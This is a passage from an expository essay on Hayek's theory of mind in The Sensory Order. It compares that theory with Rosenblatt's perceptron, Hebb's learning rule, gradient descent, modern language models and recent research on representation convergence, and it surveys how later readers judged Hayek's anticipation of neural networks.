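*P*ₐ = Σ C(*x*, *e*) *R*ᵉ (1 − *R*)ˣ⁻ᵉ · C(*y*, *i*) *R*ⁱ (1 − *R*)ʸ⁻ⁱ

where C(*x*, *e*) is the number of ways of choosing *e* inputs out of *x*, and the sum runs over every *e* and *i* for which *e* − *i* is at least *θ*. The formula gives inhibition a definite job. Hayek had no plausible hypothesis about how inhibitory connections form, and Rosenblatt did not need one here, because he put them in at random from the start.

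Learning in the perceptron depends on the "value" of each association unit, Rosenblatt's term for the strength of the signals it sends. In the simplest version, a unit gains a fixed amount of value whenever it is active and never loses it. In the version he preferred, active units gain value while inactive ones lose it, so the total stays constant. He admitted that value was the one quantity in his theory he had to postulate, though he expected it to have some measurable physical basis.

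The response units compete. In one version, the response unit that receives the strongest total signal switches on and suppresses the association units that do not lead to it. The association units that stay active gain value, so the same picture will send a stronger signal to the same response unit next time. The link between an association unit and a response unit that are active together therefore gets stronger, which is close to Hayek's rule that neurons active together become connected. However, the gain belongs to the whole association unit, not to a single connection.

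In the simple perceptron, the connections from the retina to the association units are set at random and never change. Experience therefore cannot change which association units a picture activates at first, only the response that follows. Like Hayek, Rosenblatt assumed that a system comes to group stimuli by interacting with its environment, but he built only part of this idea into his simplest machine. In Hayek's theory two sensations can grow more alike as their followings change, whereas in the simple perceptron the overlap between the association units that two pictures first activate is fixed.

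### Learning with a teacher

In the basic experiment, the experimenter shows the perceptron pictures and forces the desired response to each one, such as "1" for a square and "0" for a circle. She then freezes the units' values and tests the network with the same pictures or new ones. In another version, she lets the perceptron respond by itself and rewards correct responses or punishes wrong ones, which raises or lowers the value of the active units.

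Rosenblatt (1958) predicted scores for the forced version in "The Design of an Intelligent Automaton", an article for his laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses should respond correctly to a picture it has seen with probability 0.92, and to a new square or circle with probability 0.85. As the number of training pictures grows without limit, both probabilities approach 0.887, so it no longer matters whether the perceptron has seen a picture before. Adding association units brings this shared limit closer to 1.

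Forced responses make the perceptron a sorting machine in Hayek's sense, but the experimenter chooses the classes, as the builder of Hayek's telephone exchange does. However, she does not have to set every connection, and the network can also sort pictures she never showed it into those classes.

### Why it needs pictures that overlap

Rosenblatt used a second probability, *P*c, to explain how a perceptron can respond correctly to a square it has never seen. *P*c is the chance that an association unit that fires for one picture will also fire for another. Hayek's account lacked this measure of overlap.

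The unit with three inputs and a threshold of 2 illustrates *P*c, though this example is not Rosenblatt's. Suppose two pictures each light 30% of the retina and share 20% of the retina. The unit fires for both if at least two of its inputs lie in the shared area, which has probability 0.104. It also fires for both if one input lies in the shared area and one in each picture's unshared area, which has probability 0.012. Dividing the total, 0.116, by the probability of firing for the first picture, 0.216, gives a *P*c of about 0.54 for this amount of overlap.

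| Part of the retina that both pictures light | *P*c |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 |
| 9% | 0.22 |
| 3% | 0.07 |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of 9%, since 30% of 30% is 9%. At that overlap, *P*c equals *P*ₐ, so knowing that a unit fired for one picture doesn't help predict whether it will fire for the other. The more two pictures overlap, the more units they share.

Rosenblatt's condition for generalising to a class of pictures, say squares, is

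*P*c₁₁ > *P*ₐ > *P*c₁₂

where *P*c₁₁ is the average value of *P*c for two squares and *P*c₁₂ the average for a square and a circle. Training on squares strengthens the units that squares activate. If the condition holds, a new square will activate many of those units and relatively few of the units strengthened by circles, so the response for squares should eventually win more often than chance. If it fails, the perceptron may do no better than guessing, and the response for circles may even win. Rosenblatt reported that most simple shapes that people regard as similar can meet the condition, given suitable thresholds and numbers of connections.

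The perceptron therefore needs stimuli that are similar in some way, by sharing areas of the retina. Hayek stipulated that the balls in his sorting machine had no such similarity, and Rosenblatt analysed almost the same case. He imagined 1,000 random patterns of dots, with one response assigned arbitrarily to the first 500 and another to the rest. A perceptron can learn some of these assignments, though its accuracy falls towards chance as the number of patterns grows. It has exactly an even chance of being right about a new pattern, because a new pattern has no correct response, just as a 19 mm ball has no correct receptacle in Hayek's machine.

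In Hayek's theory, the nervous system classifies stimuli by what accompanies them, so two impulses can become alike even if the stimuli behind them have nothing physical in common. The simple perceptron has no such mechanism. Its association units are not connected to one another, and in the main analysis Rosenblatt treats every picture as a separate moment. An experimenter can force the same response to two quite different shapes, but the perceptron will not come to treat them as alike merely because they appear alongside the same things. Rosenblatt kept Hayek's idea that the perceiving system determines what counts as similar, but explained the similarity by a different mechanism.

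### Learning without a teacher

Rosenblatt also described what he called "spontaneous" concept formation. The perceptron receives a random series of pictures from two dissimilar classes. Nobody forces or checks its responses, and the network reinforces whatever response occurs. He reported that if the values of the association units also decay at a rate proportional to their size, the network tends to settle into giving "1" for one class and "0" for the other. He wrote that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had demonstrated this, and promised the details later.

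Decay is essential to the result. Rosenblatt explained in the magazine article that without it, a perceptron left alone ends up giving the same response to everything. Presumably, once one response becomes stronger than the others, each picture strengthens it further until the perceptron gives it every time. With decay, the values stop growing and tend towards levels that depend on each unit's input and activity.

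This kind of learning is much closer to Hayek, whose theory has no teacher, but the evidence for it in 1958 was thin. In the magazine, Rosenblatt reported finished simulations only for perceptrons without decay, and said that a programme to study those with decay was "in operation". In the psychology paper, which the journal received that April and printed later in the year, he reported success. He may have updated the paper before it went to press, but neither account gives figures for the simulation. He also claimed in the magazine that a perceptron with decay could be expected to sort the stimuli of any environment into meaningful classes, which goes far beyond sorting two dissimilar sets of pictures.

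### Where it failed

The perceptron did badly with relations between stimuli. Rosenblatt thought it could learn to name the colour of a stimulus on the left and the shape of one on the right, because each answer depends on a definite combination of features. But an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult, as was picking out the pattern that had appeared before a circle. He compared these limits to those of certain brain-damaged patients and concluded that the task seemed to need a system more advanced in principle.

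Hayek had expected no special difficulty here. In his account, a network sorts the relations between impulses just as it sorts impulses, and it can do this in several stages, or relays. The simple perceptron has only one stage of association units, so its failure does not refute him. The failure does show why Rosenblatt wanted more rigour from the biological theorists. Hayek had described what relays would achieve without showing that any particular arrangement of neurons could achieve it. Rosenblatt had specified his network closely enough to find out where it stopped working.

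### Rosenblatt's other references to Hayek

The article in *Research Trends* lists only three references: *The Sensory Order*, Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior*, and a January 1958 technical report by Rosenblatt himself. Rosenblatt does not discuss Hayek in the article, but he begins with an assumption that Hayek would have recognised. He had supposed from the outset, he wrote, that an organism learns to organise its sensory world. To an animal that had learned nothing, two squares would look no more alike than a square and a circle. He thought experiments had not settled the matter, because people cannot report what they experienced as infants.

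Rosenblatt gave his fullest acknowledgement three years later, in the introduction to his technical report *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1961). He took his model of the neuron from McCulloch and Pitts, and shared his preference for probability with Ashby, Uttley and several others. He wrote that the theories of Hebb and Hayek, together with Karl Lashley's experiments on brain damage, had "heavily influenced" his basic philosophical approach. He kept that sentence when the report was published as a book under the same title (Rosenblatt, 1962).

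In a historical chapter, Rosenblatt places Hebb and Hayek in the tradition of Helmholtz and "James Stuart Mill", a slip that merges James Mill with his son John Stuart Mill, who had disagreed about resemblance. He explains that Hayek treated recognising the attributes of a stimulus as essentially a problem of classification, and that this view inspired Uttley to design a classifying machine that would put it into more rigorous mathematical form. If he was right about Uttley, some of Hayek's influence may have reached the perceptron indirectly, because Uttley is one of the four authors behind the five assumptions. Rosenblatt gives Hebb more space than Hayek and calls his model more biologically detailed, though still too loose to test properly. Rosenblatt had also become more modest about his own early work, accepting in the preface that the first reports on the perceptron had lacked mathematical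 rigour, the fault he had found in Hayek.

### From citation to influence

Rosenblatt's 1958 citations show that he knew of Hayek's work and thought it worth mentioning, but not when he read it or what he would have done without it. According to the *Research Trends* article, the perceptron project had already been running for more than a year when the Navy began to support it in July 1957. Rosenblatt could have read Hayek before he started, or found him later while looking for work that supported his own. His 1961 statement is better evidence, because in it he says explicitly that Hayek influenced him and distinguishes that influence from others. However, it is a recollection written after the design was complete, and in it he always mentions Hayek together with Hebb.

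Common sources could explain much of the resemblance. In the same passage, Rosenblatt warned that theories with a common heritage in philosophy, psychology and physiology were bound to have similar assumptions. Hayek thought Hebb's theory was similar to his own in many respects, so a reader of Hebb alone could have arrived at most of the five assumptions. Lewis found that Hayek had also drawn on cybernetics, Ashby's field. Rosenblatt named a closer precedent than Hayek for the way a perceptron generalises from one pattern to another. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley had simulated a randomly connected network on a computer, and Rosenblatt called their mechanism for generalising essentially identical to that of simple perceptrons.

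The units, the mathematics and the method of generalising therefore all have other sources. The idea Rosenblatt most likely took from Hayek is that recognising something means classifying it, which he singles out when he describes Hayek's theory. Lashley is another possible source. Hayek quotes him as doubting that anyone would understand the nervous system without first explaining why different stimuli can count as equivalent, and Lashley's work gave Rosenblatt his starting point. Rosenblatt had set out to explain why brain damage tends to weaken many memories slightly, and the perceptron behaves the same way when it loses some of its association units. He soon decided that he could not explain how a brain remembers without asking what it remembers, so he extended his model of memory to cover perception. Hayek had asked the same question, but Rosenblatt does not say who led him to it.

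## How close is Hayek's network to Hebb's theory and to neural networks built today?

In 1961 Rosenblatt acknowledged his debts to Hebb and Hayek in the same sentence. Hayek drafted his ideas first, in a 1920 student paper that he did not publish, but Hebb published first. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts published a mathematical theory of networks of on-off neurons, and showed that such networks could carry out the operations of a simple formal logic. They gave no rule by which experience would produce the wiring, so someone had to work it out for each operation. Hebb offered a rule of that kind in *The Organization of Behavior* in 1949, three years before *The Sensory Order* came out.

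McCulloch and Pitts published the mathematical network before Hayek, and Hebb published the learning rule before him. Hayek would probably not have disputed either point. He wrote that his book used only hypotheses that were "common property" among psychologists, including the one that joint activity creates connections. The idea he regarded as his own was that connections create sensory qualities and do not merely modify them. That idea is already in his 1920 draft, so he did not take it from Hebb, but others had not seen the draft and could not build on it.

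In his preface, Hayek explains why he published despite his doubts. He thought Hebb much more competent than himself on technical matters, but felt that Hebb had worked out the physiology so fully that the general principles were less clear than they might have been. Hayek cared more about what a theory of this kind would mean than about its details, and he hoped the two books would complement each other. In a footnote he calls Hebb's theory the closest approximation to his own. In other footnotes he refers readers to Hebb for matters he had left out or only touched on, such as the timing of impulses and how the brain goes on representing an object after the stimulus has stopped.

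### Hebb's rule

Hebb stated his rule in words. If one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some change takes place in one or both cells that makes the first better at firing the second. Later researchers turned this into a formula:

Δ*w* = *η* · *x* · *y*

Here *x* is the activity of the sending unit, *y* is the activity of the receiving unit, and Δ*w* is the change in the weight of the connection between them. The learning rate *η* is a small number that sets how fast the weight changes. If *η* is 0.1, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.5, the weight grows by 0.05. If either unit is inactive, the weight stays the same.

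Hayek shares the core idea that impulses occurring together acquire a connection or strengthen an existing one. He does not say by how much, so one could not use his version to calculate what a network will do after a given series of experiences. In Hebb's wording, the first cell must help to fire the second, which strengthens the connection in one direction, whereas Hayek inferred from joint activity that connections run both ways. The formula is closer to Hayek on this point than to Hebb's own words, because swapping *x* and *y* leaves the product unchanged.

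Hebb also proposed that once a group of cells has become connected, the cells excite one another in loops and so stay active for a while after the stimulus has gone. He called such a group a cell assembly, and he believed that trains of thought consist of one assembly setting off the next. Hayek wondered whether the impulses in a "following" might form stable groups of this kind, but said he could not examine the question without going further into physiology than he wished. He therefore describes what an impulse evokes, but says much less about what keeps the evoked impulses going.

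Neither rule is enough for a working network. The formula can only increase a weight when the activities are positive, and Hayek, in stating his rule, mentions only forming and strengthening connections. Rosenblatt already had to add decay when he let a perceptron learn without a teacher.

### The two networks part by part

The table compares Hayek's network with a typical neural network today, such as the one in a language model, a program that produces text.

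| Part | Hayek's network | A present-day network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Nerve cells that fire fully or not at all | Simple units that usually take any value in a range |
| Strength of connections | Stronger or weaker, but without numbers | A weight, positive or negative |
| Layers | Many levels, which overlap | Layers in a fixed order, often dozens |
| Direction of flow | Both ways, joining activity already under way | Usually from input to output |
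| Learning rule | Impulses that occur together become connected | Each weight moves in the direction that reduces an error |
| Error signal | A failed expectation, with no rule for changing connections | A number for every weight |
| Objective | None | A formula that people choose |
| Data | Whatever the animal and its ancestors meet | A collection that people assemble |

Hayek's network is less crude than its all-or-nothing impulses suggest. He held that thicker fibres deliver stronger impulses, that a longer train of impulses can have more effect than a short one, and that some connections work only with support from others. An impulse can therefore belong to a class more or less strongly. For this reason, he thought "evaluation" would often be a better word than "classification". He had the idea of a graded connection but no quantity to represent it.

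Hayek's levels resemble the layers of today's networks more closely than those of the simple perceptron, whose first set of connections is fixed. Today's networks usually learn the weights of all their layers, so two inputs that produce quite different patterns of activity before training can produce nearly the same pattern afterwards. Hayek's theory requires this kind of change when sensations grow more alike.

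Hayek's distinction between the map and the model also carries over quite well. The weights of a trained network, like the map, are a lasting structure formed by past examples. The activity that a particular input produces is temporary, like the model. But in Hayek's comparison with a war game, the moving pieces leave tracks that gradually change the board, so an animal learns as it acts. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before the public uses it, so the earlier text in a conversation affects what the network does next without changing the weights.

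### Learning with a target

Developers train most networks by gradient descent. The method needs a measure of error, and it changes each weight according to how that weight affects the error.

Take the unit from the first section, with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and leave out the threshold so that its output is simply the total, 0.6. Suppose the designer wants an output of 1 for this example. A common measure of error is half the square of the difference between the output *y* and the target *t*:

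*E* = ½(*y* − *t*)² = ½(0.6 − 1)² = 0.08

The program next finds the slope of the error for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would rise if the weight increased. Here the slope is (*y* − *t*) multiplied by the input on that connection, which gives −0.4 × 1 = −0.4 for the first weight and −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so increasing either weight would reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds 0.04 to the first weight and 0.02 to the second. The weights are now 0.84 and −0.38, the output is 0.65, and the error has fallen to about 0.061.

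Now suppose that the designer had wanted an output of 0 for the same inputs.

| | Target of 1 | Target of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before learning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Output after one step of gradient descent | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| Output after one step of Hebb's rule | 0.675 | 0.675 |

Gradient descent raises the output in one case and lowers it in the other. Hebb's rule makes the same change in both cases because its formula includes only the activities of the two units, not a target.

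In a network with many layers, the designer specifies a target only for the final output. A procedure called backpropagation starts from the error in that output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate the slope for every earlier weight. This determines which connections should change, in which direction and by how much, a problem Hayek left open when he said that people form new classes after their expectations fail.

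The target and the measure of error make up the objective, and Hayek's theory has no equivalent. His discussion of bodily needs comes closest. He says that hunger disposes an animal towards certain kinds of action and makes it more receptive to certain stimuli, and that things that satisfy a need acquire a special significance for it. Hunger also strengthens the representation of eating, as in the dog example, but this only selects among outcomes that existing connections already represent. Hunger enters the network as additional impulses, which become connected with whatever else is active. It does not measure how well the network performs, and Hayek gives no rule that would weaken a connection because it led the animal away from food.

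Hayek points out that a structure is more likely to last if it can remember which events usually come before harmful ones and respond to the warning. This helps to explain why there are animals that learn. But surviving doesn't show an animal which of its connections to change, and if it dies, it can't change them at all.

A failed expectation does not supply an objective either. Hayek says that it introduces an inconsistency into the model, and that reclassifying things removes the inconsistency. This describes what successful learning would achieve. A designer who uses gradient descent has to choose a formula for success before learning starts, but Hayek's theory has no designer and no formula. Whether a chosen objective also prevents the result from being a spontaneous order is a separate question.

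### Predicting what comes next

Early networks such as the perceptron usually learned from labels that an experimenter chose. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text, so nobody has to label the correct answers. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the text. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69.

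This is much nearer to Hayek's account of anticipation, in which new signals correct what the animal already expects. Hayek also pointed out that his ball-sorting machine produces nothing it could sort in turn, whereas in the brain the impulses that classify are of the same kind as the impulses they classify. A network that labels pictures resembles the ball machine in this respect, but a language model both takes in and produces tokens, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

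Prediction can also make two tokens alike in something close to Hayek's sense. The words "sofa" and "couch" share few letters, but they appear in similar sentences and similar words come after them, so a network that predicts well will come to treat them in nearly the same way. Hayek's "following" is broader, because it includes whatever has accompanied a stimulus as well as what has come after it. In both cases, though, the likeness comes from what a thing occurs with rather than what it is made of.

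However, expectations in Hayek's network result from connections the animal has already formed, whereas in a language model, mistaken predictions cause the training program to change the weights. People also chose next-token prediction as the objective, and chose the text. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers or ratings of its replies, which gives people a role somewhat like that of Rosenblatt's experimenter.

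Another difference is that language models learn mostly from text written by people whose senses had already sorted stimuli into colours, sounds and smells. Hayek wanted to explain how this sorting arises. A language model is therefore a poor test of how a sensory order first arises, but a better test of whether that order can be picked up second-hand.

### Teaching colour to a blind person

Hayek had considered that question himself. If a colour consists entirely of its relations to other qualities, someone blind from birth should be able to learn a good deal about colour. He would start from what she already knows, such as space, shape and movement. She can feel the heat of a distant fire and hear a distant sound, so he would explain that the eye detects other qualities at a distance. He would then say that these qualities vary in several ways at once, like tones that range from bright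 to dark and from loud to soft, and that in groups they can harmonise or clash.

Nobody had tested how far such lessons could go. Hayek thought the main reason was that nobody had described the order of the colours in terms that also apply to the other senses, so the teacher would lack the words. He was encouraged by the writings of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. They showed him that a blind person can use the names of colours so well that others do not notice the person is blind. John Locke had made fun of a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Hayek found the comparison less absurd than Locke did, since psychologists by then knew that some people connect colours with sounds. But he did not expect the lessons to succeed completely, just as he did not expect the deaf scientist to learn everything about music from descriptions.

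A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, except that the blind person also knows about space, warmth and sound. Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT models to judge how similar pairs of stimuli are. They used six datasets from earlier research on people, covering pitch, loudness, colours, consonants, taste and timbre. In all six, the models' judgements correlated significantly with the human ones.

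*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a standard method in perception research for deriving an order from such judgements. Researchers ask "how similar are the two colors?" for every pair, then arrange the colours as points so that similar ones lie close together. Human answers produce a circle. When Marjieh and colleagues analysed language models' answers, they also recovered the colour wheel, along with the spiral that represents pitch. The models had therefore reproduced the circular order in which colours appear to people, not the linear order of wavelengths.

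Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much information about perception can be extracted from language. One of the models they tested, GPT-4, had also learned from images, so GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are better stand-ins for a blind learner. All three models are now old. Their training text probably included plain descriptions of the colour wheel, but Hayek's teacher would have used such descriptions too, so this is not an objection here.

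The models' agreement with people has limits, as Hayek would have expected. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared four GPT models with people on a different task, rating how strongly each sense is involved in a concept. Three of the four models came within a cosine distance of 0.1 of the human ratings, where 0 means the same pattern of ratings, and the larger models came closer than the smaller ones. But every model was significantly further from the human ratings than people were from one another. The gap could consist of distinctions that are missing from the training text. It could also arise because the models produce their ratings in a different way than people do, which is the interpretation given in the study.

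The method has its own problem, because points in a space have to obey certain rules. For instance, the distance from *a* to *b* must equal the distance from *b* to *a*. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human judgements of similarity break such rules. Hayek's theory can allow for this. For example (the example is not his), if impulse *a* evokes four units and impulse *b* evokes only two of those four, then all of *b*'s following belongs to *a*'s, but only half of *a*'s belongs to *b*'s. So *b* could seem more like *a* than *a* is like *b*. A colour wheel cannot show this asymmetry, so it may leave out part of the order it is supposed to represent.

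These experiments support Hayek's claim that people can put much of the sensory order into words and that a learner can recover it from those words, but not his stronger claim that a colour is nothing more than its place in that order. Someone who believes that red has a quality of its own can accept all these results, because she can also believe that red is related to orange and green.

### Do separate networks learn the same relations?

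Hayek thought that no two people have quite the same map, because a complete match would require the same history and the same anatomy. He admitted that it is hard to say what "similar" means for whole systems of relations, and illustrated it with two people discussing a walk, each with a map of the region. The maps use different projections, show different details and date from different years, but the two can usually still agree on which point is which.

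Researchers now study the same question in trained networks. A network's representation of an input is the set of values its units take for that input. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues summarise it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as the claim that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if one handles images and another text. According to the hypothesis, this suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

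Two networks can have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare these values one by one. As *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains, they give both networks the same inputs and compare the relations among the results. One common measure uses nearest neighbours. If the inputs are pictures, the researcher takes each picture, finds the ten others that the first network represents most similarly, does the same for the second network, and counts how many appear on both lists. If four do, the score for that picture is 0.4. This measure defines each picture's position only by its relations to other pictures, as Hayek did with the knots in his rubber net.

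However, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues found that these scores are inflated by the size of the models and by the way researchers combine comparisons across many layers. To correct for this, they calculated the scores that would arise by chance if the inputs were shuffled, so that a picture in one network no longer corresponded to the same picture in the other. After the correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs no longer rose much with model size, but measures based on nearest neighbours still did. Larger models were increasingly similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

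Hayek's map, which he compared to a railway diagram, has this same character. The finding therefore fits his picture of similar but unequal maps better than a picture of networks that all arrive at one exact copy of the world. He did not predict it, though, and it may not last. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested dozens of vision and language models and argue that the correction itself can remove the overall trend when a researcher compares many pairs of layers, keeps only the highest score and then corrects that score for chance. They conclude that agreement on the overall arrangement remains an open question.

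Researchers also disagree about where the likeness comes from. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which are mostly weights. It used centred kernel alignment, a measure of how closely two overall arrangements match, where 1 is a perfect match. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. The study concludes that much of the likeness comes from the networks' shared design and that training makes them less alike. But Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable for comparing models of different sizes, so the figures do not show whether training makes networks agree more about neighbours.

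Hayek would not be surprised if the networks' design contributed to their similarity, since he expected brains to resemble one another partly because of their anatomy. But this contribution weakens any argument that infers a common reality directly from similar representations. Similar data also weaken it, because many language models learn from much the same text, and what they learn, like an animal's map, reflects only what they have encountered. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that some of the apparent agreement is spurious correlation. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", although it finds no consensus about what the networks are converging on.

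Hayek's theory suggests that anticipation might be part of the reason networks develop similar structures, because networks that have to predict the same events would need to capture many of the same relations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines whether training for consistent predictions has this effect on world models, a question that earlier work on images and text had largely left aside. World models are networks that learn to predict how a situation will change after an action. They are closer than language models to Hayek's dog, which tries out routes round a fence before it moves.

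How closely any of these networks agree depends on which relations have to match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that a loose enough standard makes agreement almost trivial. For example, suppose two networks each represent three inputs as three points in three-dimensional space, and each network's points lie in independent directions from the origin. Some linear transformation, a mixture of stretching, rotating and shearing, will always carry the first set of points exactly onto the second, whatever the networks have learned. If the standard also requires all the distances to match, networks of different designs will generally fail it. Hayek's isomorphism was an exact standard, but he needed a looser one for the likeness between two brains, and he never got further than the two people comparing their maps.

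## Do later readers agree that Hayek anticipated neural networks?

*The Sensory Order* had few readers for a long time, but most people who have written about it since the 1980s agree that it resembles connectionism. They disagree about how close the resemblance is, whether the book influenced anyone who built a neural network, and whether Hayek was right about the mind.

Hayek had a well-placed supporter in Heinrich Klüver, who wrote the book's introduction. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) describes Klüver as an important figure in the Macy Conferences, the meetings where scientists from many fields developed cybernetics. Klüver thought the theory suggested definite experiments, and that psychologists might even create sensory qualities nobody had ever experienced. E. G. Boring, a leading historian of psychology, reviewed the book, but *"Socializing" the Mind and "Cognitivizing"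 Sociality* (Marsh, 2011) calls its reception lukewarm. In a 1975 article excerpted by Contemporary Thinkers, Rosemary Agonito wrote that philosophers had largely ignored the book.

Two psychologists, Walter Weimer and David Palermo, tried to change this in 1977 by inviting Hayek to a conference at Penn State with a panel on his book. Marsh heard that J. J. Gibson, a well-known psychologist of perception, snubbed Hayek there, although he had apparently welcomed the book. Interest grew slowly after that. Feser (2007), in *Hayek the cognitive scientist and philosopher of mind*, found that most of it came from economists and political scientists who wanted to know what the book meant for Hayek's social thought.

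According to Marsh, some later readers think the world has neglected a prescient theory, while others think Hayek's admirers have overstated it. They disagree partly because calling Hayek a forerunner can mean three different things. It can mean that he had the idea early, which one can check from dates; that he influenced the people who built neural networks, which requires evidence that they read and used his work; or that his theory is correct, which depends on experiments and on arguments about the mind.

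### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper, a friend of Hayek's, soon doubted that the theory was correct. Hayek sent him the book in late 1952, and *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (Feser, 2012) quotes from Popper's replies. In December Popper wrote that he could show that a causal theory of human language was impossible, but that he could not show the same for perception. In January he praised Hayek's "splendid effort" towards a theory of the mind below the level of language, but added that no physiological approach could explain how people use language to describe and to argue.

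Popper took most of this division of language from the psychologist Karl Bühler. *The Mind-Body Problem and Social Evolution* (Birner, 2002) explains that Bühler thought language first expressed a speaker's inner state, then served as a signal to others, and later described things. Popper added argument as a fourth function. A cry of pain expresses an inner state, and a bird's alarm call makes other birds take off. Unlike these, a description such as "there was a hawk here yesterday" can be false, and an argument can be invalid.

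A smoke alarm shows why this is a problem for a causal theory, though the example is not Popper's. Smoke enters the alarm, a current changes and a buzzer sounds. If burnt toast sets it off, every step works just as it would in a fire. The people who installed the alarm, not the chain of causes, settled whether the buzzer is "about" fire, smoke or the current in the sensor. If a nervous system is also a chain of causes, Hayek has to explain what makes one of its states a description of a fire, and a false one when there is no fire.

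Hayek's theory gives part of an answer. In his account, the model in an animal's brain evokes expectations, which new sensory signals can contradict. An animal that smells smoke and expects flames can therefore be wrong even if no outside observer judges it to be. But this is still a theory of perception, which Popper had not ruled out. It does not explain what makes an argument valid, because validity does not depend on what anyone expected.

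Hayek never finished his paper "Within Systems and About Systems", which Birner has suggested was at least partly a reply to Popper. The draft appears in the collected edition of Hayek's psychological writings. Feser considers the reply suggested by the draft and by related remarks in Hayek's published work, and concludes that Popper's challenge remains unanswered. He also notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam later developed an argument similar to Popper's, apparently without knowing of it.

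Language models now produce descriptions and arguments through entirely causal steps, which counts against the view that a causal system could not produce such sentences. Popper's defenders can reply that the people who wrote the training text and those who read the output give the sentences their meaning, as the installers do for the alarm, so the models' fluency alone does not settle the matter.

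### Did he have the idea early?

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman was one of the first scientists to take a renewed interest in the book. In 1982 he credited Hayek with independently reaching the idea that synapses change with learning. Hayek's 1920 draft is evidence that he did not get the idea from Hebb, though he never claimed it as his own.

In *Hayek: Cognitive Scientist Avant la Lettre*, Marsh (2010) argues that Hayek's 1920 draft already contains a tentative connectionist theory, which undermines the belief that McCulloch and Pitts were the first connectionists in 1943. The neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster also called Hayek the first, unrecognised pioneer of the theory that networks in the cortex underlie cognition. Hayek's draft did come earlier than McCulloch and Pitts's work, but it stayed unpublished.

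The 1952 book also contains important ideas that Hayek did not have in 1920. Oliva traces its account of purposive behaviour to cybernetics, particularly to negative feedback, in which a system uses its distance from a goal to correct its course. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used this principle to explain purposeful action. On their account, someone reaching for a pencil keeps correcting the movement according to how far the hand still is from the pencil. Wiener and Bigelow had come to the idea while trying to predict the paths of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. Hayek started work on his book in 1945, and his explanation of how an animal keeps to its goal relies on the same principle, which he learned from people who designed machines.

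Smith (1997), in *The Connectionist Mind*, makes the most detailed case that the finished book is connectionist. He contrasts connectionist networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules for handling units that already have a meaning, such as "cat". In a connectionist network, a pattern of activity across many units can represent "cat", and each unit takes part in many patterns. A unit therefore has no significance apart from its position in the network, and Hayek says the same about a nerve impulse. Smith finds other similarities. Hayek rejects the idea of memory as a storehouse, his inhibitory connections work like negative weights, and his network distinguishes degrees as well as kinds.

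These are likenesses in structure. They show that Hayek had the right sort of network but not that he knew how to train it.

Marsh raises the same worry when he asks whether Hayek's defenders have been too charitable, given that Hayek offers nothing precise enough to fit any current model. He replies that Hayek aimed for an "explanation of the principle", which shows how a kind of phenomenon can arise but not its particular details. Marsh considers connectionist theories to be typically relational, to classify things in a hierarchy and over a wide range, and to let perception and memory affect each other. Hayek's theory has all of these features. But they do not include a rule for adjusting connections, so a theory could have them all without explaining how to build a working network. Feser grants that Hayek foreshadowed connectionism but thinks the point is of "merely historical significance".

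Readers who look for a forerunner can also find agreement where there is little. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white world. Jackson argued that she would still learn something when she first saw red. Marsh finds an uncanny similarity between this conclusion and the one Hayek reaches in his discussion of the deaf scientist, but *Hayek's Speculative Psychology* interprets Hayek's discussion differently.

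*Hayek's Speculative Psychology, The Neuroscience of Value Estimation* (2013) agrees that Hayek anticipated Jackson's thought experiment, but holds that he immediately saw it was of no use to science. This is the better reading, because Hayek thought the deaf scientist would miss only distinctions too numerous to describe, whereas Jackson argued that physical facts leave something out in principle.

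### Did he influence the people who built networks?

There is much less evidence here, and Rosenblatt is still the clearest case. Smith mentions a 1988 article in which Jack Cowan and David Sharp suggest a link between Hayek's work and Boltzmann machines. These are networks whose units switch on and off partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the signals they receive. Smith doesn't say whether Hayek's work influenced these machines or only resembles them.

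Marsh notices a striking resemblance between a passage in Hayek and particle swarm optimisation, a method in which many simple searchers look for a solution and copy one another's best results. This does not show that the method's inventors had read Hayek. There is better evidence that Hayek influenced multi-agent modelling, in which researchers simulate many interacting individuals. Marsh says this field has taken a great deal of inspiration from him, but he says so while discussing Hayek's theory of social order, not the network in *The Sensory Order*.

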